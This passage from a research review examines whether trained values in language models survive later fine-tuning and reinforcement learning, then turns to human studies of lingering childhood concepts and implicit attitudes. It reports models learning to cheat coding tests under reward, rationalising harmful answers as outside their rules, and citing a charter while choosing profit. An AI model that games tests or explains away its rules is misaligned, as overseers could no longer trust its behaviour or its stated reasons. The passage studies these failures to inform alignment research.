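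Yet when Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to the final layer's activity, the probes separated safe from harmful text best in the model whose lessons had begun at 0% of pretraining. The tags probably explain most of this. To predict a tag wherever harmful text appears, a model has to learn which text is harmful, and the model with the earliest start was trained to do this throughout pretraining. Without tags, an early start improved the separation only slightly.

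So the model that best separated harmful from safe text was not the safest with ordinary sampling. SafeBeam is designed to use that separation, while ordinary sampling doesn't necessarily use it, which is probably why SafeBeam benefited from the earliest start.

The starting points also differ in how much safety data the models trained on. Lessons accompanied all 600 billion tokens in the first case, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That rules out the explanation that only the amount matters and more is always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of timing. Comparing the model that started at 20% with one trained on lessons from the start, but only four-fifths as densely, would show whether timing mattered, because both would have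 trained on the same number of lessons.

### What did the preferences have to survive?

The three studies measure different things, and each leaves a different question open.

| Study | What differed in pretraining | What remained after later training | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | The base model, Llama or Gemma | Different rankings of agency and communion words, until about 100,000 comparisons | Which part of pretraining caused the difference |
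| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AIs | 13% misaligned choices, against 35% | Whether early reading helps, or only more reading |
| Sam and colleagues | When safety lessons began | Differences in how often models went along with harmful requests | Whether timing or the amount of safety data mattered |

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence that a preference survives, because they created the preference themselves and measured it before and after identical post-training. Christian and colleagues tell us more about how a preference fades, because they measured it repeatedly during training. Their result also suggests that early changes in post-training may not predict later ones well, because a gap that is narrowing quickly can stop narrowing.

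The later training did not clearly oppose the preference in either study. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when it does. The researchers took pretrained models and, much as in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained them on documents about how an AI should behave. In the main experiment, they trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that assign ships to trade routes according to a fair-minded charter, even when another choice would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

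When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter about as often when they asked about it in conversation.

In CoinRun, too, a few separating examples were enough to change what the agent pursued. The large effect of the 164 examples is less surprising given that no others in fine-tuning showed which motive should take priority. A few examples that bear on a preference from pretraining may remove it, even after it has lasted through millions of irrelevant ones.

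### Do values go deeper when the concepts are already stable?

Sam and colleagues' conjecture implies that a value taught over coarse, unsettled concepts will be shallower than one taught later. The clearest evidence against it would come from giving two models the same lessons in the same amount, one before its concepts settle and one after, and finding that the early lessons last longer. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but several results come close.

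If a model learns lessons more deeply once its concepts are stable, starting safety data 60% of the way through pretraining should protect the model from later training at least as well as starting at 20%. In the original study, however, the 20% start did best under ordinary sampling after training on mathematics, and the researchers describe early starts, at 0% or 20%, as the ones that helped. The conjecture could still be right, because the model that started at 60% had read only half as much safety data as the one that started at 20%.

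It is also unclear which concepts were stable. Before the lessons began, the models had been trained only on safe text. By 20% or 60% of pretraining they probably had good concepts of language and everyday things, but they can't have learned much about harmful requests. The lessons therefore taught the concept of harm and the attitude to it together, rather than teaching a value over a concept the model had already refined.

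In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of training data while keeping the amount equal. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining set. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training.

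The model trained on reflections throughout followed the constitution more faithfully than the one trained on them only late. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. With a smaller model and less pretraining, the difference was only about 4 points. The model with reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the one with late reflections ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model trained without reflections.

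These results count against the conjecture, at least for broad values. The model with late reflections had more settled concepts when it read them, yet it applied the values less widely. Late reflections worked equally well or slightly better for resisting jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. This agrees with Sam and colleagues, who found that training for refusals does not need to start as early as possible.

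Models may learn to refuse requests differently from how they learn to weigh values. When Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that produces refusals, all their models became easy to jailbreak, but the ones trained on reflections throughout pretraining still made the best choices in the dilemmas. Refusal may depend on one narrow mechanism that post-training can build late, while weighing truthfulness against care has to work in many situations, and a model encounters more of those over the whole of pretraining.

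However, early teaching gave the model an advantage in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers had the same style and values as the reflections. The advantage did not appear with ordinary answers to the same prompts. A value may therefore survive post-training inside the model without affecting how the assistant behaves.

Evidence about skills and knowledge also favours starting early. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a fixed amount of text about music, varying how much of it came in pretraining and how much in post-training, and then trained them on chemistry. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at music straight after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. They retained the most when each stage included some of the text.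 *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise recommends adding specialist text as early in training as possible. Values may behave differently, but these results make it less likely that everything a model learns early is shallow.

Feng and colleagues also found that when post-training ran until the models stopped improving, models with and without early music text were about equally good at music. They differed only after the chemistry training. A test straight after post-training can therefore miss the kind of depth that the conjecture is about.

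The charter experiment supports the same conclusion as the dilemmas. Baines and colleagues taught a motive to models that had finished pretraining, whose concepts of fairness and profit should have been about as stable as they ever become, and 164 examples overrode it. They did not teach the same motive early to another model, so a motive taught early might have been overridden too.

None of these studies includes a model that received its lessons only early in training. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the model trained on reflections from the beginning was also trained on them in the middle and at the end. It may have done better because the reflections appeared alongside more varied data, or because some of them came after its concepts had settled. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model is regularly trained on a little of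 the data planned for later. The paper suggests that the early exposure matters most, but the method continues it throughout training because nobody knows when the sensitive period ends.

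## Does a trained value survive further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

A trained value often lasts through later training that has little to do with it. But even harmless training can erode it, and training that rewards the opposite behaviour usually overrides it. How much of the value remains depends largely on the training method and on whether the later training still includes earlier material. Sometimes a model still reproduces a rule that it no longer follows.

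### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

Developers usually run SFT before preference optimisation, so the second stage shows how well values learned during SFT persist. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. At each saved checkpoint, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They measured drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints.

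Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, both shifts matched the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

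Preference optimisation on two popular data sets shifted stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but less so for climate change, where one algorithm raised support by 0.27. The researchers think the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in the data mostly differ in length, tone or style, and take nearly the same stance.

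To test this, the researchers made preference data from 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the supportive answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that stops widening the gap once the chosen answer is far enough ahead, raised it by 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, didn't raise it, though shifts were larger when the researchers weakened the penalty. When the opposing answers were the chosen ones, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the SFT model had rarely opposed immigration.

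A stance learned in supervised fine-tuning can survive later training because the later data are unrelated to it, or because the algorithm keeps the model close to where it started. Its survival in either case doesn't show that the stance is deeply rooted.

### Can more training reset an opinion?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and trained models on reworded versions. The share of training answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They scored each model by dividing the number of its answers that matched that group's majority by the number that matched either group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model matched both majorities equally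 often.

Copies of one Llama model were fine-tuned on eleven different mixtures of party opinions, producing eleven models whose scores for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Each model was then trained further on every mixture. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model's starting score made little difference. All eleven models reached a score of 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic.

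Models trained with DPO kept much more of their first opinion. With balanced data they stayed close to their starting point, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to 0.5. Some models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, never returned to 0.5 with any mixture. This is probably because a strongly partisan model gives the same answer every time, so there is no better answer to reward.

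The models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO kept the most of their original opinions. But Liu and colleagues used the original mixture in every stage except the last, so these models had two stages of training on those opinions, while models trained with only SFT and DPO had one. The extra stage could partly explain why their opinions persisted more.

A model's training history also affected how easily its opinion could be changed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on the opposing group's answers. Models that had leaned the same way throughout training switched on 20% to 28% of the questions where they had sided with their own group, compared with 35% to 83% for models whose opinion had reversed during training. The reversed models had learned the opposing answers first, so returning to an old opinion seems easier than acquiring a new one. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*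 (2026) describes a similar effect in safety training. After later fine-tuning has weakened a model's safe behaviour, new safety examples restore it substantially faster than the original examples taught it.

### Harmless training can wash out a behaviour

The later training in these experiments covered the same opinions as the earlier training. Wash-out is more surprising when the later data are unrelated to the trained behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested for this in the two *Model Spec Midtraining* models, versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the philosophy of impermanence, one with synthetic documents and one without.

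De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both models on ordinary instructions and answers. At its worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the model with them had lost 39%. Both models' scores rose on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, after the original fine-tuning had lowered them. A developer who tested only the models' abilities would have seen the extra training as an improvement. Each percentage comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

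The harmless data may not have been neutral. Qwen3-32B had apparently written the answers itself, without the philosophy. Liu and colleagues found that a model's answers can pass on its values even when the questions are not about opinions. They had partisan models answer sets of 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' opinions leaned towards those of the model that had written the answers. If the same happened here, the ordinary answers both crowded out the philosophy and taught the model to behave as it had before.

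When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own ordinary answers into the philosophy training from the start, the model kept both the good behaviour and most of its ability in science. Adding these answers only afterwards restored its ability but eroded the behaviour. This is probably because the mixed training had to fit both kinds of example, while the later training no longer rewarded the philosophy. The mixture also made the behaviour more resistant to a separate round of harmless training.

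Later training can also weaken the parts of a lesson that it leaves out. Baines and colleagues used documents to teach models the conventions of an invented programming language, "Python 4". They then fine-tuned the models on code that used four of the rules and neither used nor contradicted four others. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the first four more often and the other four less often. These rules are coding conventions, not values, but a constitution has the same problem if its developers demonstrate only some of its clauses.

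In the same researchers' shipping experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter before fine-tuning, and 19% of the time if it hadn't. Removing worked examples of those two clauses from the documents eliminated about a quarter of this gain in the largest model and about two-thirds of the gain in a smaller one.

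### Does reading about good AIs survive training in reasoning?

Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs still affected a model's choices after ordinary post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by Tomek Korbak and colleagues in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, one on the same number in which they behave badly, and one on neither. All three were then trained to reason with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. None received safety training, which would have made the documents' effect harder to isolate.

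The three versions still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents mostly scored alike, and as well as or better than the third. All three averaged about the same on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Training on bad examples occasionally helped more than training on good ones.

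The OpenAI researchers conclude that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training. But the differences shrank as the tests became less like the documents, so there may never have been much effect on the agent tasks, which may explain part of the result. The documents also amounted to only about 340 million tokens, and they came late. In Tice and colleagues' study, documents that came late seemed to have a less durable effect.

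What a model has read may also affect its choices less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Baines and colleagues trained a model with either SFT or reinforcement learning on shipping decisions in which the charter and profit agreed. In cases where the charter and profit conflicted, having read about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by about 34 percentage points after SFT. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only about 8 points, and the models chose profit slightly more often than not. The training decisions were consistent with either motive, so the training method itself seems to affect which motive a model ends up with.

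### How much does memory protect?

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, offer a simple mathematical account of why some lessons last. In their model, an agent must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often each choice has earned a reward. Suppose that people have rewarded the rule h times in some situation, and that the agent then enters a setting that rewards only the task. After n further rewards for the task, the probability that it breaks the rule is

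f = (1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

After 100 lessons in the rule, the probability of a violation starts at about 1%. It rises to 11% after 12 rewards for the task and to 50% after 100 rewards. Brennan and colleagues also calculate when the first violation becomes more likely than not, if someone checks one choice after each reward.

| Lessons in the rule | First violation likely after | Half of all choices break the rule after |
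|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 rewards for the task | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |
| Any number, if the agent forgets old lessons | 5 at most | 7 at most |

Teaching the agent a hundred times as many lessons delays a full reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation only about tenfold. Small chances add up, so a violation becomes likely long before violations are common. Running many copies of the same agent also makes an early violation more likely. The agent in the last row moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, so no amount of earlier teaching protects it for long.

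Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same setting to test whether replay (continued training on old examples) could substitute for counting. After about 139 lessons per situation, they switched to rewarding only the task. A network that replayed its whole history broke the rule with probability 0.12 after 21 task rewards, close to what the formula predicts. Networks trained on only the newest example broke it with probability above 0.97 after three or four rewards.

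Early lessons last only if there are many of them and the agent keeps them. Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the networks started in the setting that rewarded only the task, the one with full replay still broke the rule about a tenth of the time after 20,000 rounds of human rewards, while one without replay fell below that level within about 30 rounds. For the counting agent, the order of training makes no difference in the end, because its formula uses only the totals.

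This helps to explain Liu and colleagues' results. In a second round of SFT, the model behaved much like a learner without replay and took on the values in the latest data. DPO keeps comparing the model with its starting version, which works somewhat like a memory of earlier training. The parallel is loose, because Brennan and colleagues studied networks that choose between two actions based on two numbers, and they don't claim that language models work the same way. Their replay also differs from de la Fuente and Conmy's, which uses a model's ordinary answers and mainly protects its abilities. The formula suggests that protecting a value would involve replaying the examples that taught it.

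### When later training rewards the opposite

Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, for example when a model can pass a coding test by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied how rewarding bad behaviour affects a model that has already learned to avoid it. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and gave it character training, which teaches a model the character described in a written constitution. The constitution's five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and favour certain cheeses. The original model did not have the last two preferences, so any sign of them came from the training.

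The researchers taught the models the rules using documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the models learned them well. The researchers then used more reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests under certain conditions and still penalised such answers otherwise.

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. Halfway through, on test requests of the kind where harmful answers were rewarded, the character-trained models gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model at the same point. By the end, the rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other requests, the final rate was still 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so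 the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one set of new tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, even when the training included conversations that rewarded following the constitution. Those conversations included questions about not gaming a measure, but what the models learned from them did not carry over to writing code.

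The trained values survived better in behaviour that the later training did not reward. After the same coding training, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks. Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more on a test of honesty, but barely affected the character-trained models. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, while the preference for America often faded, even when nothing in the training opposed it. This fits Ngo's account, which predicts that vague values change more readily than well-defined ones, since a list of cheeses is easier to apply than loyalty to a country, but one pair of preferences is weak evidence.

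Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reason given for the rules. One constitution gave no reason, one told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and one derived the other rules from the interests of the United States. The reason made little difference to how the models behaved after the later training. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which examples with ethical reasoning generalised better. But the third constitution gave an indirect reason to avoid harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Concern for the victim might have held up better.

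The rewards were also deliberately extreme. Throughout the first experiment, the model earned rewards for complying with harmful requests, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating. Rarer mistakes in the rewards might do less damage. Each constitution went through character training only once, and all the experiments used one model.

### A rule kept in words

Khursheed and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote before their harmful answers. Before 92% of these answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request. In one case, the reasoning described a homemade blade as "just a small weapon", and in another it treated a crime as acceptable because it was not lethal. Researchers call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. The original model, after the same training, reasoned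 in this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

The character-trained models kept mentioning the rule, so further training had not erased it. Khursheed and colleagues also tried putting the constitution in the models' instructions or starting their reasoning with a reference to it. Neither brought harmful answers back down to near their earlier level. If the models had only failed to recall the rule, these reminders should have helped more.

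The value may have survived while its concept narrowed, so that the model still treats serious harm as something to avoid but no longer counts small weapons or non-violent crimes as serious harm. Training encouraged this split by rewarding the model for answering some harmful requests and refusing others. A model that had learned to consult its rules could do both by deciding that the rule applied only to the requests it was rewarded for refusing.

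But the models may only have learned what to write. Their character training included examples of considering the constitution before answering, so they would tend to mention their rules whatever they decided. If a model with this habit writes that its rules forbid harm, the easiest way to then justify a harmful answer is to write that the rule doesn't apply. The original model had less of this habit, so it had less need to write such justifications. If so, the gap between 92% and 34% partly reflects how often each model discusses rules.

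Researchers could help separate these explanations by describing the same acts to the models, without requesting help with them, and asking whether the acts would cause serious harm. If a model classified the homemade blade as harmless, its concept would seem to have narrowed. If it classified the blade as dangerous but still helped someone make one, the concept would be intact and the reasoning would be an excuse. Researchers would also need the models' answers from before the later training, because the original concept may never have covered every case.

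Baines and colleagues observed something similar without any narrowing. Their models that reasoned before choosing a ship sometimes quoted the charter, used it to rule out some of the options, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. In the main experiment, the model that still endorsed the charter after 164 examples favouring profit followed it less as the fair choice became more expensive. Without those examples, the price made little difference. So the model had come to treat the charter as one consideration among others instead of a rule, and asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change.

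### Can reinforcement learning make good behaviour last?

Reinforcement learning can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported experiments at OpenAI in which they replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations. In these conversations, the model was rewarded for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

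The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and helpfulness. A version whose new conversations were all about health also did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the gains came from what they rewarded rather than the topics. The model also refused more often, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

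Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the good behaviour would last by fine-tuning the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a version from before any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales where higher is better.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewards for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
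| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to the second model's other behaviour. The character-trained models similarly changed most in the situations where they earned rewards and kept more of their earlier training elsewhere. In both studies, earlier training did more to limit the spread of the new behaviour than to stop the models from learning it.

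The comparison is weakened by the fact that the first model had gone through no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make existing behaviour harder to dislodge. Fine-tuning their other comparison model on the same bad advice would have tested this. They did use that model in an experiment with prompts, where an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score by 0.25 and the beneficial model's by 0.12. An instruction to act as a good adviser helped both about equally. Rewarding beneficial traits therefore seems to make a model harder to push in a bad direction with prompts, but this experiment didn't test whether it also makes the model more resistant to further training.

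The damage may have stayed narrower because the second model had a finer concept of bad conduct, which separated bad medical advice from bad conduct in general and let the model learn one without the other. Or both models may have had the same concept, and the second had a stronger habit of behaving well outside medical advice because it had practised more. Test scores can't show which explanation is right. Probes fitted before and after the reinforcement learning could, by showing whether the model's representations of the two kinds of behaviour had moved apart.

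## Do old concepts and attitudes remain underneath the new ones?

Old concepts often seem to remain, at least in part, after people or networks learn new ones, but the evidence that old attitudes remain is weaker. A learner may give the new answer because the old concept is gone or because something suppresses it, and ordinary behaviour looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore also test learners under difficult conditions, such as a time limit or a brain disease, or measure how quickly they relearn what they seem to have lost. They have studied people's everyday concepts and racial attitudes, the first language of a speech-recognition network, and the behaviour that language models acquire in pretraining in these ways.

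### Adults in a hurry

*Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001) reports three experiments in which undergraduates decided as quickly as possible whether words named living things. They were over 50 milliseconds slower and almost 10 percentage points less accurate for plants, such as "tulip", than for animals, such as "tiger". They were also about 50 milliseconds slower and over 12 percentage points less accurate at denying that natural things that move, such as oceans and blizzards, are alive than at denying that things like napkins and desks are. These are the same two mistakes that the invented girl made when she cared about clouds but not trees.

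Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, found the same pattern in university biology professors. The gap between plants and animals was smaller than in students but still present. Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* reports that the professors did not do much better than the students with nonliving things such as clouds and rivers.

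In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) extended the method to ten areas of science. They had 65 students judge 200 statements as true or false. Half of the statements had the same answer under intuition and science, and the other half had opposite answers.

| Area | A statement on which they conflict | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict | Time when they agree | Time when they conflict |
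|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living bodies | Coral is alive | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Fractions | 1/13 is greater than 1/30 | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |
| Heat | Coats produce heat | 85% | 61% | 3.59 s | 4.15 s |
| Evolution | Humans are descended from chimpanzees | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |

Conflict made the students less accurate in all ten areas and reliably slower in eight. The delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, so students were slower even when they gave the scientific answer. The results for evolution are harder to interpret. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the students had probably never learned the science, and answers from those students can't show whether an old idea remains beneath a new one.

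Physicists are a better test because they certainly know the science. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 of them. They were right about physics statements 96% of the time when intuition agreed with science and 81% of the time when it didn't. The conflict slowed them by 0.64 seconds on physics statements, but by only 0.27 seconds on biology statements. Years of work in a field therefore don't seem to remove the conflict there.

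### When a disease removes the newer concept

People with Alzheimer's disease make similar mistakes without a time limit. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon (2008) read 24 patients and 40 healthy adults a list of animals, plants, natural phenomena and manufactured objects, and asked whether each was alive.

| Group | Called nothing nonliving alive | Called natural things such as fire alive, but no objects | Called some manufactured objects alive too |
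|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults, average age 20 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Healthy adults, average age 74 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Patients, average age 81 | 29% | 21% | 50% |

The patients' answers followed a pattern. All of them said that all four animals on the list were alive, and a third said that an aeroplane was, but only 4% said that a table was. When Zaitchik and Solomon asked what it means to be alive, about half of the patients mentioned movement or activity, whether their disease was mild or more advanced. But 78% of those with mild disease also mentioned something biological, such as eating or growing, compared with only 20% of those with more advanced disease. The patients seem to have lost much of their biological knowledge, while movement stayed as important to them as before.

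The patients were about seven years older than the healthy older adults, so age could explain part of the difference between the two groups. The result for healthy people in their seventies is surprising because psychologists had generally assumed that the concept of a living thing stays fixed after adolescence.

### Suppressed or replaced?

The coexistence view holds that the old concept stays active and that adults have to suppress it, which takes time and sometimes fails. This explains why the old concept can still slow down a physicist or a biology professor, which it could not do if the new concept had simply replaced it. It also explains why the old answers return when a disease damages either the newer concept or the ability to suppress the older one.

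Children who are better at suppressing a first response seem to acquire the new concept sooner. Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020), in *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, tested 83 children aged 5 and 6. Those who were better at inhibiting responses and switching between rules had a more advanced understanding of life and death, even with factual knowledge held constant. Working memory and general reasoning ability made no such difference. Tardiff and colleagues think that an earlier theory of animals as beings that act on purpose interferes with children's efforts to build an understanding of biology.

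Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested ways to reduce the conflict. In one experiment, students saw scientific diagrams between the statements, and in another they had a lesson that corrected common misconceptions. Both made students more accurate on counterintuitive statements, but neither made them faster. If the help had let students bypass the old idea, they should have become faster too. They might improve only in accuracy if it helped them choose the scientific answer after both ideas had come to mind.

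The conflict already appears in childhood. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, gave a similar test to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children were about 18 percentage points less accurate on statements where science and intuition disagreed, and a lesson of about seven minutes improved their accuracy on those statements by 9 points. A child who has just learned that trees are alive may therefore give the right answer in class while still relying on the older concept in much of what she does.

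The replacement view's best reply is that hesitation need not come from an old concept. People seldom talk about tulips being alive, so someone who had never held the childish concept might hesitate too. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students. They measured how often the words in each statement occur together in ordinary language, and had people rate how well its subject fits the intuitive theory. Both measures predicted speed and accuracy, but fit with the intuitive theory explained three to five times as much of the variation, so word association alone is a poor explanation. Still, an adult who had only noticed that most living things move might show the same pattern.

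A quick wrong answer can also come from a lesson learned too broadly, rather than from a misconception left over from childhood. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, asked 953 people which of two dropped objects would land first. The influence of some misconceptions increased with training, and physics teachers seemed to hold on to some of them. For example, students who have learned that all objects fall equally fast in a vacuum sometimes apply this where air resistance matters.

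The replacement view can also account for the patients. Healthy adults keep noticing which things move by themselves because they need to. A patient who has lost the biological concept of life may start using movement to judge what is alive, without having kept a childhood concept for 70 years. Zaitchik and Solomon's explanation is partly similar. They propose that biological concepts degrade while the perception of agents is spared, but they also suspect that the early link between being alive and being an agent has persisted since childhood.

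So the evidence favours coexistence in the sense that the old distinction still affects adults' judgements, but it doesn't show that the whole childhood concept survives. If the girl's whole concept survives, her concern for clouds might survive with it, but if she has kept only a sensitivity to movement, there may be no old attitude left to recover.

Only one of these studies links the leftover distinction to anything like a value. Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, gave 169 Americans the test of living things twice. The size of a person's gap between animals and plants was very stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between sessions, and it predicted attitudes, such as whether they thought humans have the right to extract natural resources. This may mean that people care less about things that don't immediately strike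 them as alive. It could equally mean that people who care about nature think about plants more often and so recognise them faster.

### Racial attitudes that people no longer state

The best-known evidence that an attitude persists beneath a newer one comes from a study published in 2006 by the psychologists Andrew Baron and Mahzarin Banaji. They gave white American 6-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults a version of the Implicit Association Test designed for children. Participants used two buttons to sort faces as white or Black and words as good or bad. In one round, white faces shared a button with good words, and in the other, Black faces did. Someone who sorts faster in the first round is said to have an implicit preference for white people.

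This implicit preference was about the same size at all three ages. But when Baron and Banaji asked participants directly whom they preferred, the 6-year-olds clearly favoured white people, the 10-year-olds did so less, and the adults expressed no preference.

The adults may still have had their childhood attitude and learned to overrule it, but the study can't establish this because, as in the research on children's fear of death, the researchers saw each person only once. Similar averages at 6 and in adulthood could mean that the attitude lasts, or that people of every age pick up the same associations from the society around them. Some adults may also have hidden a preference they knew they had. And Baron and Banaji did not measure the participants' concept of race, so the study can't show whether an attitude survived a change in that concept.

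Critics also doubt that the test measures an attitude. It is fairly unreliable for individuals. When adults take it twice, their two scores typically correlate at only about 0.5, much less than in Rissman and Liu's test of living things. The scores also predict behaviour only weakly. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined the results of nearly 500 experiments that had tried to change implicit responses. Many had succeeded, though usually only slightly, but the changes in scores did not lead to changes in behaviour. One possible reason is that the test partly measures which associations people know, whether or not they agree with them.

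Later research suggests that implicit preferences are hard to change quickly but are not fixed in childhood. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues reported that nine exercises reduced implicit racial preference immediately, but none still had an effect hours or days later. The preference might have returned because it had remained underneath, or because people went back to the same surroundings. Tessa Charlesworth and Banaji analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took on a public website and found that implicit racial bias fell by about 26% between 2007 and 2020. The people who visited the website changed over time, so this doesn't measure change within individuals, but it is hard to reconcile with an attitude that stays the same from age 6.

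In the later experiment most relevant to refinement, Miao Qian and colleagues (2019) trained Chinese 5-year-olds to recognise individual Black faces. Many people find it harder to tell apart faces of a race they rarely see, so the training taught the children to distinguish members of a group they had tended to see as alike. With a second session a week later, the training reduced their implicit bias against Black people, and the reduction was still there after 70 days. Training with white or Asian faces had no such effect. The attitude seems to have weakened when the category became finer. The children's judgements of the individual faces would show whether their bias weakened towards everyone in the group or mainly towards the people they had learned to recognise.

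### A network that forgot its first language

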